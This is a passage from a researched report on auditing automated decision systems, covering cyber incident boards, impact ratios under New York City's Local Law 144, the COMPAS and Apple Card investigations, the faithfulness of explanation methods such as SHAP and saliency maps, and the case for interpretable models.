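Senator Ed Markey introduced the more powerful version in September. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, an independent five-member board would investigate major cybersecurity incidents, publish its findings and be able to subpoena evidence. It would also run a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses, much as Shneiderman recommended. In November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres proposed a board within CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Infosecurity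 Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that a majority of members would have to approve each investigation and that the board's reviews would not assign liability.

By Shneiderman's criteria, Markey's board would have independence and subpoena power, while the House version would be less independent because it would be part of an existing agency. Neither board could enforce its recommendations, but neither can the NTSB, which Shneiderman took as his model. The boards differ more from his proposal in what they would investigate. Both bills are about cybersecurity, so neither board would investigate a bank that wrongly refused thousands of loans unless someone had also broken into its computers.

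## Can an audit succeed without explanations?

Most of the oversight Shneiderman proposed would work on a model nobody can explain, and some auditors already work without explanations. They count whom a system selects or refuses, read what its developers wrote about its purpose, and check the records of what it did. If this evidence is enough for a verdict, auditors could skip explanations and spend the time on larger samples and better records.

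### Evidence, proof and design

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) compares explanation with two other ways of holding AI systems to account: theoretical guarantees and empirical evidence, meaning measurements of overall performance. An automatic landing system can be justified by having fewer accidents than human pilots, even if nobody has explained any single landing. Some discrimination shows up only in the totals, because each loan refusal may have a respectable reason while women still get fewer loans than comparable men. Explanations also cost money to engineer, and requiring them could push a developer to replace an accurate model with a worse one that people can follow.

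American law already relies on this kind of evidence in places. Someone hurt by a badly designed product can recover damages without showing how the manufacturer arrived at the design. In employment and housing cases, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or sex can be enough to require the decision-maker to explain itself, though they don't replace the explanation.

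A theoretical guarantee is a proof that a system has some property, like the proofs behind encryption. It is the best evidence available, but it requires an exact definition of the problem and the solution. A bank could prove that its software never lends more than £50,000, but it could not prove that the software is fair until someone had defined fairness just as precisely.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues still see a role for explanations. They think statistics suit problems where people can fully define a good outcome and can accept some harm occurring before they measure it. Statistics also cannot settle who was to blame for one particular decision. For Doshi-Velez and colleagues, an explanation need only show how far a given input influenced the output. An auditor can often find that out by changing the input and running the model again, as Collier did at St George's, so an auditor who runs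 such tests is still using explanations in this sense.

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, is more sceptical of explanations. He argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody chose it for a purpose and must have had grounds for thinking it fit. An auditor can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how they tested the result. Kroll would also measure the system's inputs, outputs and effects. He worries that an explanation of the mechanism may be a "just-so" story that makes a bad model look sensible. He gives the example of a credit model that learns that well-dressed people repay their loans. Nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, so a proper review should reject the model even if the correlation is strong.

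But the reviewers first have to discover that the model uses clothing. Design documents record what the developers wanted, which may differ from what the model learned. For example, the classifier for posts about religion had a clear purpose, but it sorted them by the word "Posting". Kroll would answer that developers should find such faults by experiment, and that deploying a system without adequate checks is malpractice. He also concedes that the people who need design records for a review generally can't get them, and that no audit is guaranteed to uncover a system's mechanism.

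### The impact ratio

The simplest outcome test compares selection rates. If a hiring tool selects 30 of 100 applicants in one group and 50 of 100 in another, the impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Under the "four-fifths rule", which *Null Compliance* (2024) describes as a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and justifies a closer look. To reach 0.8, the tool would have had to select 40 applicants from the first group.

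The ratio does not account for differences between the applicants. Suppose a bank lends to 80% of people with a long credit history and 20% of people with a short one, whatever their sex. If 60 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women have a long history, the bank lends to 56 men and 32 women, an impact ratio of 0.57. But an auditor who compared only men and women with equally long histories would find no gap, because they have the same chance of a loan. To choose between the two results, the auditor has to decide whether the bank may fairly favour people with a long history, which can't be determined from the figures.

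### New York City's hiring audits

New York City used this ratio as the basis for the first law requiring audits of commercial hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor that must test the tool's disparate impact, meaning its unequal effect on different groups. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the details. Every year, the auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary. The auditor can do the calculations from a spreadsheet of applicants and results, without an explanation of the tool's behaviour or even a look at the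 tool.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers for employers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the law requires no particular action on the results, although other discrimination laws still apply. One of the worked examples in the rule has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. Under Local Law 144 alone, an employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool.

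A single selection can also noticeably change some of the ratios. In another of the rule's examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would raise it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, though these women would still count in the ratio by sex. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists the impact ratio and the reliability of the data among the challenges met in building audit software for the law.

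Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers soon after enforcement began in July 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools influence hiring enough for the law to apply. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, but this is weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because an employer with a bad result has good reason not to publish it and risk a discrimination claim.

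DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which Timko and Schmidt wrote for a consultancy that sells the audits the law requires, summarises the findings. The city had examined 32 companies and found few problems, while the Comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations, some of them about the quality of the audits and the independence of the auditors. Most of the staff's test complaints never reached the right department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full but declined to start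 looking for violations beyond those people report.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department had a larger budget, more staff and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still depends on its own agencies to disclose which AI tools they use. Requiring explanations would not have fixed these failures, because an employer that can decide the law does not apply to its tool could avoid publishing an explanation as easily as a ratio.

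### The COMPAS risk score

American courts use COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The news organisation ProPublica audited it in 2016 without seeing the formula. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's reporters obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The percentages below come from ProPublica's counts.

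| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among people with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

The third and fourth rows contain ProPublica's main finding. Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a medium or high score, while low scores among defendants who did reoffend were more common for white defendants.

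ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that Northpointe disputed the analysis and denied that it accurately reflected the results of using the model. The company could defend the score with the last row of the table, which shows that a medium or high score meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for both groups. Kroll describes this equal meaning as a design requirement of the score.

Both sides can be right about the figures because the two measures of fairness conflict when arrest rates differ. Let p be the share of a group with a new arrest, v the share of people with a medium or high score who have a new arrest, and t the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had given such a score. Then:

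share wrongly scored as risky = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t

Suppose v is 60% and t is 70% in both groups, so a risky score means the same for everyone and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders. If p is 50% in one group and 40% in the other, the tool wrongly scores 47% of the people who do not reoffend in the first group as risky, but only 31% in the second. If the developer instead makes the error rates equal, with 30% of people who do not reoffend wrongly scored as risky and 70% of reoffenders caught in each group, a risky score means a 70% chance of a new arrest in the first group and 61% in the second. Only equal arrest rates or perfect predictions would remove the conflict.

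Kroll accepts that the disparity follows from the arithmetic, but he still considers the audit useful because it revealed a problem nobody had observed before. A harmless defendant with a high score may have to post bail when a similar person of another race would not. The audit revealed much less about why the disparity exists. Arrests depend on the police as well as on offending, so part of the gap in arrest rates may come from where officers patrol. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found an important error in the two-year data sets, which makes the arrest rates in the table less certain.

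ProPublica also could not show what role race played inside the formula. Its reporters calculated that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal records. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* later reconstructed parts of the formula from public data and contradicted some of ProPublica's claims about it. When age was treated differently, the scores did not necessarily depend on race. The paper also suggests that officials may often have miscalculated scores, a problem separate from the formula itself.

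### Apple Card

New York State's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, had much better access when it investigated Apple Card, a credit card that Apple offered with Goldman Sachs. In November 2019 an entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not tell him why. According to the department's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), investigators read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and obtained lending data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. They analysed the data with regression, which compares people while holding other factors equal.

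They found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, deliberate or otherwise. The regulator did not publish the factors it held equal or the size of any remaining gap, so outsiders can't check the analysis. The choice of factors matters, as the example of long and short credit histories shows. The regulator also warned that credit scores can carry past discrimination forward even when a lender obeys the law.

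The investigators also asked the bank to explain its decision for each person who had complained to them, so this was not purely an outcome test. The bank named factors such as income, debt and missed payments, and none was unlawful. Many couples had assumed that shared finances would mean equal credit limits, but often only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had a much longer record of borrowing.

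The regulator could use the regression to clear the bank of discrimination, but not to explain why a woman's limit was so much lower than her husband's. It criticised the companies for leaving applicants without this information. Federal law required the bank to explain refusals but not low limits, and new customers had to wait six months before they could appeal, a rule the bank dropped soon after the complaints. Apple's website now sets out the main factors in credit decisions, and the companies started a programme that tells some refused applicants how to qualify.

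### Finding the cause and the remedy

An employer with an impact ratio of 0.6 would also need to know the cause before choosing a fix. The ratio could be 0.6 because few qualified members of the first group saw the job advertisement, or because the tool learned from the choices of biased managers.

Auditors under Local Law 144 are badly placed to find the cause. Most employers lease their tools, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data or to how the tool works. The law puts no duties on vendors and gives no guidance on fixing a tool. In December 2025, New York State added disparate impact to its human rights law. According to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, an employer can defend a tool by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for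 the business, and that no less discriminatory practice would serve. An impact ratio can start a disparate impact case, but it contains no information that would help the employer defend the tool or the court decide the case.

Two methods get closer to the cause of a disparity. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tests AI agents on invented profiles that differ only in the person's name. If the decision changes, the name caused the change. This is evidence about how the agent decides, which an impact ratio would not provide. Each trial is a single call to the model, so the test can't trace the disparity to a step in a longer hiring process. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) looks for the source of a disparity one decision at a time and treats the results as evidence for a human reviewer. It uses public data sets, so it doesn't show how well the method would work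 on an employer's live system. Like Collier's experiment, both methods explain a decision by finding what would have changed it.

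## Do explanations describe the model correctly?

When an auditor changes only the name on a job application and the model's decision changes, the auditor has seen both decisions. A surrogate tree or a set of Shapley values describes more broadly how the model works, and that description may be wrong. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2020 that there is usually no correct answer to check it against.

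Researchers can partly get round this by building a model they fully understand, such as the two-input loan model, and checking whether a method describes it correctly. If the method fails on that model, it is hard to trust on any other. But success on a small model is weak evidence that the method works on a network with hundreds of inputs, so researchers have also devised indirect tests for models that nobody understands.

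### Removing inputs

Many of these tests involve removing inputs and checking how the model's score changes. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two common measures. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the tester removes the inputs listed in the explanation, and a large fall counts in the explanation's favour. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when the tester keeps those inputs and removes the rest, so a small fall is better.

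Suppose a bank's model starts every applicant at 0.1, adds 0.5 for savings, a guarantor or both, and adds 0.3 for a steady income. An applicant with all three gets a score of 0.9. One explanation of that score names her savings, and another names her income.

| Explanation | Score without that input | Comprehensiveness | Score with only that input | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
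| Steady income | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Comprehensiveness favours the explanation that names income, while sufficiency favours the one that names savings. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these two measures and a third can each rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They argue that this happens because "faithful" leaves open what an explanation claims about the model. An auditor therefore has to establish what an explanation claims before choosing a test. If the bank says that the applicant's savings alone would have earned her a loan, the auditor should keep only the savings. With a threshold of 0.6, the claim is true. If the bank says that it would have refused her without her savings, the auditor should remove them, and the claim is false.

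Some tests are too easy to be informative. One checks whether the scores for all the inputs add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods designed to add up this way pass automatically. SHAP, one of these methods, passed in the loan example even when two auditors reached different findings about postcode. Other results depend on what the tester puts in place of a removed input. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of filler, such as noise or a plausible patch of background, can change the ranking of methods for explaining images.

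### Fidelity can differ between groups

Fidelity is easier to measure, but a surrogate with high average fidelity can still match the model poorly for some groups. Suppose a surrogate matches the bank's model on 940 of 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 94%. If 40 of the 60 mismatches fall in a group of 100 people, fidelity is 60% in that group and 97.8% among everyone else.

Such a surrogate could make a discriminatory model look fair. Suppose the model refuses 70 of the 100 people in the group and 270 of the other 900, or 70% against 30%. If the surrogate accepts 40 of the 70 people the model refuses in the group, its refusal rate for the group is only 30%. If its 20 mistakes among the other 900 are 10 extra refusals and 10 extra acceptances, its refusal rate for them is also 30%, and the two groups appear to be treated equally. An auditor should therefore calculate refusal rates from the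 model's own decisions, not a surrogate's.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for gaps in fidelity between groups in four data sets, which covered income, law students' bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They trained a neural network and a simpler statistical model on each, then explained both with LIME, SHAP, a decision tree and an additive model, which sums a separate effect for each input. The largest gap was in LIME's explanations of the network that predicted bar exam results, where fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21 percentage points below the average. On the income data, LIME's fidelity for men and women differed by about as much. The gaps on the medical and reoffending data were mostly under 3 points.

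SHAP showed no fidelity gaps between groups when it used every input, because its scores then add up to the model's output by design. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited it to fewer inputs, as people often do to keep an explanation readable. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest, so an auditor can't identify it by size alone. Retraining LIME to concentrate on its mistakes narrowed the gaps on three of the four data sets but did not close them, and training the decision trees on equal numbers of examples from each group mostly didn't help. Measuring fidelity separately for each group takes an auditor little work if group labels are available.

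### Image explanations that ignored the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. These maps are the highlighted images that the Pisa survey calls saliency masks. The researchers replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the model has learned, so a map that describes the model should change.

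Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the classifier. Maps from two others, the plain gradient (how much the score responds to a small change in each pixel) and GradCAM, did change. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had lost their weights, but the map no longer matched the original on which pixels counted for the decision and which against.

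In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained new models until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. These models did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the model had learned to recognise it.

An auditor of a program that reads X-rays could easily be misled by a map like this, because the outline of a lung seems a sensible thing to highlight. The weight test can reject a method with little effort, but running it requires white-box access. Passing the test proves much less than failing it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats it as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet, and a method that coloured pixels by an arbitrary formula based on the weights could pass. Researchers still use the test. In *Disentangling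 Visual Transformers* (2025), randomising the weights of an image model built to be interpretable changed its maps a great deal.

### Methods that contradict each other

An auditor who plans to trust what several explanation methods agree on may find that they conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

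Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on data about defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. One neural network was trained on seven facts about each defendant. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked those facts in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on the loan data, which had 20 inputs, and more still on news articles. When two methods each listed the 11 most important words in a sentence, they usually gave fewer than one in ten of them the same rank. LIME and SHAP did agree closely about photographs when both worked with large patches instead of single pixels.

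Two conflicting explanations may both be correct because they answer different questions. LIME describes how the model behaves for applicants similar to a given one, while SHAP compares that applicant with a baseline. An auditor who asks why the bank refused one woman and accepted another can rule out methods that don't answer that question.

Practitioners seldom resolved conflicts this way. In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. Participants often chose a method because it had better theory, was more recent, or gave an explanation that matched their intuition. An auditor who followed intuition would tend to confirm existing suspicions. The paper's best-known figure, that 86% of practitioners used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know what to do, comes from only 14 people who had met the problem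 at work.

Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove them correct either, since they can share a mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. Agreement about such a model may partly reflect that training.

### What an attribution score cannot show

Suppose two models each use income as their only input. The applicant earns £30,000, and the baseline is someone who earns £20,000. Under model A, the score rises steadily from 0.4 at £20,000 to 0.6 at £30,000 and keeps rising. Under model B, it rises from 0.4 at £20,000 to 0.8 at £25,000, then drops to 0.6 at £30,000 and keeps falling. SHAP attributes +0.2 to income in both cases. A pay rise would help the applicant under model A and hurt her under model B, but nobody could tell which from the +0.2.

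*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its main theorem covers methods with two properties, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The scores must add up to the difference from the baseline, and if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score must depend only on that input's effect. The theorem also assumes that inputs can vary continuously, that the baseline includes cases some distance from the applicant, and that the model belongs to a family flexible enough to behave one way near her and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks generally meet this last condition, but linear models don't.

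Now let an auditor use only the attribution score to decide whether a higher income would lower the applicant's score. Sensitivity is the chance of answering "yes" when that is true, and specificity is the chance of answering "no" when it is false, each taken for the worst case among the possible models. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 50% sensitivity and 50% specificity. If the auditor's rule guarantees 90% sensitivity, it can guarantee at most 10% specificity. The auditor could do equally well by ignoring the model and answering "yes" nine times out of ten.

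This result is about guarantees, so attribution methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, one of them on credit approval. They varied one input at a time to see how the models behaved, then tried to predict this behaviour from the attribution scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on single pixels in images.

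The +0.2 is still correct as a measure of how the applicant's score differs from the baseline's, but it is a mistake to use it to predict what a change would do. To find that out, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly with the input changed. They calculate that, if the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries would be enough to check whether small changes in ten inputs matter, with no false alarms and a more than 90% chance of detecting an effect. The auditor would need to be able to query the model freely.

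### Evidence from 2026

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when equally accurate models rely on different inputs that carry similar information. Suppose income and postcode are closely related, and two training runs on the same data produce equally accurate models, one relying mainly on income and the other on postcode. A faithful ranking would put income first for one model and postcode first for the other, so it would not be stable. If the ranking stays the same, it must be wrong about one model or leave the two inputs unranked. An auditor's finding that postcode matters most therefore applies to the audited version of the model and may not hold after retraining.

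Direct experiments have also given weak results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for 116 features, which are patterns of activity inside a language model, with the effects of strengthening or weakening those features. In the linear version of the test, the size of a feature's score correlated at only 0.26 with the size of its effect. SHAP predicted the direction of the effect no better than chance. The weights of a simple linear model did better, with a correlation of 0.41.

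In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) conclude that post-hoc explanation is not worth pursuing, because a surrogate is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They propose that experts instead check a system's outputs against established knowledge and real results. This suits a program that diagnoses disease, since doctors can eventually find out whether it was right. It helps less where a rule forbids certain reasons for a decision.

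By late 2026, auditors had some tests that could rule out certain explanation methods and others that could check a specific claim, but none that could show a method was faithful in general. Auditors can still use an explanation to decide which inputs to test directly.

### The case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should avoid the problem by using models they can follow directly when decisions seriously affect people's lives.

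Rudin's central argument is that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box perfectly, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a user may not know which cases those are. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's outputs can give a false reason, for example if a surrogate uses race to imitate a model that relies on age and criminal record. Explanations can also leave out too much. Rudin shows two nearly identical saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute".

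The argument is strongest when someone, such as a refused applicant, needs the true reason for one decision. Auditors looking for leads can tolerate a surrogate that is wrong in 6% of cases, provided they know its error rate for each group and check anything important against the model itself.

Rudin also has practical objections to complicated models. The COMPAS risk score uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. The score also leaves out how serious the current charge is, and a judge who does not know this cannot sensibly adjust for it.

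Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules that a program called CORELS learned from the Florida data. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. CORELS searches for the list that minimizes the error rate plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, for example, it adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rudin reports that the three rules are about as accurate as COMPAS.

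### Would interpretable models be less accurate?

Krishna and colleagues' results on tabular data are closer to Rudin's view than to the common reply that complex models predict better, which they give as a reason for developing post-hoc methods. On the German loan data, logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs, was right 74% of the time and the neural network 70%. On the data about defendants, both were right 84% of the time. These were small data sets and ordinary models, so the results don't show whether a complex model would predict better for a large bank.

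Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data of this kind. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box and then explain it, but an interpretable model did as well as the black boxes and won a prize. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%, and her team gained more from being able to see and correct errors in the data. She suspects that many data sets allow many equally good models, so at least one is likely to be simple.

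Much of this evidence comes from projects Rudin worked on, and she accepts that interpretable models can take more effort and expertise to build. Even a small loss of accuracy can also matter, since a bank that makes a million lending decisions would get 10,000 more of them wrong if accuracy fell by one percentage point.

Images are harder, because people can't interpret a rule about a single pixel. Rudin describes a neural network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts it has learned, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It was about as accurate as the networks it was based on, and the comparisons it displays are the ones it uses to classify the bird. But a neural network still computes how similar the parts are, so an auditor can see that it matched two throats but not which features made them similar.

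For text, the company Guide Labs built a language model with eight billion parameters, or learned numbers, whose outputs pass through a layer of concepts that people can name. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, report that its average benchmark results were within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with two to 16 times as much computing power. They also found that the penalty for interpretability stayed small and fixed as their models grew. But part of each prediction bypasses the named concepts, so an auditor would need to know how large that part was for the output being audited. The model also has more than 33,000 concepts, which makes it much more complex than a list of three rules.

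### Auditing an interpretable model

If the bank used a short list of rules, an auditor could read the reason for any refusal from the rules and would not need to measure a surrogate's fidelity. The auditor would still have to test error rates by group, find out where the rules came from and confirm that the bank's software applied them. The program at St George's was also readable, and the senior committee that reviewed it saw nothing wrong.

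Rudin suggests two possible requirements. The stronger would ban a black box for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. An auditor enforcing it would need the training data and a definition of "equally well", perhaps for each group as well as overall. An auditor who failed to find such a model would not have shown that none exists. The weaker requirement would make a company that introduces a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. An auditor could check those figures on the same test data and ask how hard the company had tried to build a good interpretable model, since a bank that wants to keep its neural network has little reason to do so.

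Published audits of interpretable machine-learning models in use are hard to find. The comparison with COMPAS used past records, and the FICO contest judged models that no bank was using. The closest precedent is the Commission for Racial Equality's inquiry at St George's, where people had written the program's rules by hand. COMPAS itself might be easy to audit, since Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could follow it if the company published it. An auditor would then need permission to read the formula more than a method for explaining it.

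## Can an auditor trust explanations supplied by the audited company?

When a bank gives its auditor an explanation, it has usually chosen the model, the explanation method and the method's settings, and it benefits if the auditor finds nothing wrong. Explanation methods produce unintentional errors, but a bank that fears a discrimination claim has a reason to prefer errors in its favour. Companies can also make explanations misleading on purpose, though they may not need to, because they can often pick the most flattering of several defensible explanations.

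An auditor paid by the company has a conflict of interest too. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* recalls how banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate packages of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. If one agency doubted that a package deserved the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. An auditor who rejects a bank's explanations of its AI model could lose the client in the same way. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a similarly unequal relationship between AI companies and their outside evaluators, who have no uniform rules to rely on.

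### Why the company's choice is hard to contest

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish situations in which people share a goal from those in which their interests conflict. A company that develops skin-cancer software with doctors wants its explanations to help them. A bank that has refused a loan wants its decision to stand, while the applicant may want grounds to challenge it. For conflicts like this, Bordt and colleagues' argument has five steps:

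1. The bank gains from giving an explanation that nobody can contest.
2. An explanation can build trust, or help someone challenge a decision, only if it is true.
3. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision.
4. The bank can therefore choose among many plausible explanations, and nobody can prove its choice wrong.
5. An examiner who checks the explanations needs to query the model, and can then test the model's decisions directly instead.

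The fourth step depends on the third. If each decision had one true reason, an examiner with enough access could show that the bank had given a different one. Even if true reasons existed, the bank would still have the same incentive, and the advice to test decisions directly would still apply.

A company can choose between correct explanations that disagree, as the two Shapley calculations did about the refused applicant's postcode. Bordt and colleagues list four choices that affect an explanation: the method, its settings, the group of people used for comparison, and the model itself. On a German credit data set, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. On data about diabetes patients, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions but could have quite different SHAP explanations, even for a patient on whom they agreed. These experiments show how much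 freedom a company has to choose its explanation, but they did not measure how often companies abuse that freedom.

Even when a decision has no single true reason, some explanations are better than others. An auditor can check the claim that an applicant would have got the loan with a different postcode by querying the model twice. The bank can still choose which true statement to offer, but a regulator could reduce that freedom by fixing the method, the settings and the comparison group in advance. The bank would still choose the model, but if it actually uses that model, an explanation of that model is the relevant one.

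Bordt and colleagues call a company's explanations useless once an examiner can query the model. An auditor could still treat them as claims to test. If the bank's letters say that postcode plays no part in its decisions and the auditor finds that it does, the false letters are themselves a finding. Bordt and colleagues oppose relying on the company's explanations, but they accept tests that resemble explanation methods, as long as the examiner designs and runs them.

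Their criticism covers post-hoc explanations of single decisions. They expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this in settings where the parties' interests conflict.

### Checking explanations from a sample of decisions

Suppose a consumer group distrusts the bank and asks applicants to send in their applications along with the bank's decisions and explanations. The group cannot submit invented applications or see the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study what an auditor in this position can establish from a random sample of cases.

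In their framework, a local explanation consists of a region of similar cases and a simple rule for that region. For example, the bank might say that it refuses applicants in their thirties whose repayments exceed 40% of their income. The explanation's error is the share of people in that region for whom the rule gives a different decision from the model. The auditor sets a tolerance, say 10%, and tries to estimate how many of the bank's explanations have a larger error.

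To check one explanation, the auditor needs other applicants from the same region. If the region covers a share λ of all applicants, a random sample of n applicants should contain about n × λ from that region.

| Share of applicants in the region | Expected number in a sample of 10,000 | Sample needed to expect 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 100 million |

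An auditor might hope to make up for this by combining many rough checks from different regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this cannot always work. They construct models for which a few cases in each region reveal nothing about how many explanations are bad. Let λ now be the share covered by the smallest region and ε the margin of error the auditor allows. Whatever procedure the auditor uses, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate has at least a one-in-three chance of being wrong if

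n ≤ c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are fixed numbers. When ε is small, the sample the auditor needs grows almost in proportion to 1/λ, so explanations that cover a tenth as many people need nearly ten times as many cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a procedure that works when the regions are large enough. It splits the sample in two and uses one half to check the explanations in the other.

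The region an explanation covers can become extremely small when a model has many inputs. In one theoretical example, the data lie on three spheres, one inside another, and each explanation draws a straight boundary between the two possible decisions. For a point on the outermost sphere, the explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that limit is about one case in 1.2 billion.

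Real credit data may be easier to audit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that explanations that aim to cover as many cases as possible can be audited on tables with few inputs. Their lower bound also concerns the worst case, and their framework leaves out Shapley values. The consumer group might still catch a false letter if it found two people in the same region whom the bank had treated differently. But even a full check would establish only that the rules match the decisions, and an explanation that passes can still mislead in some other way.

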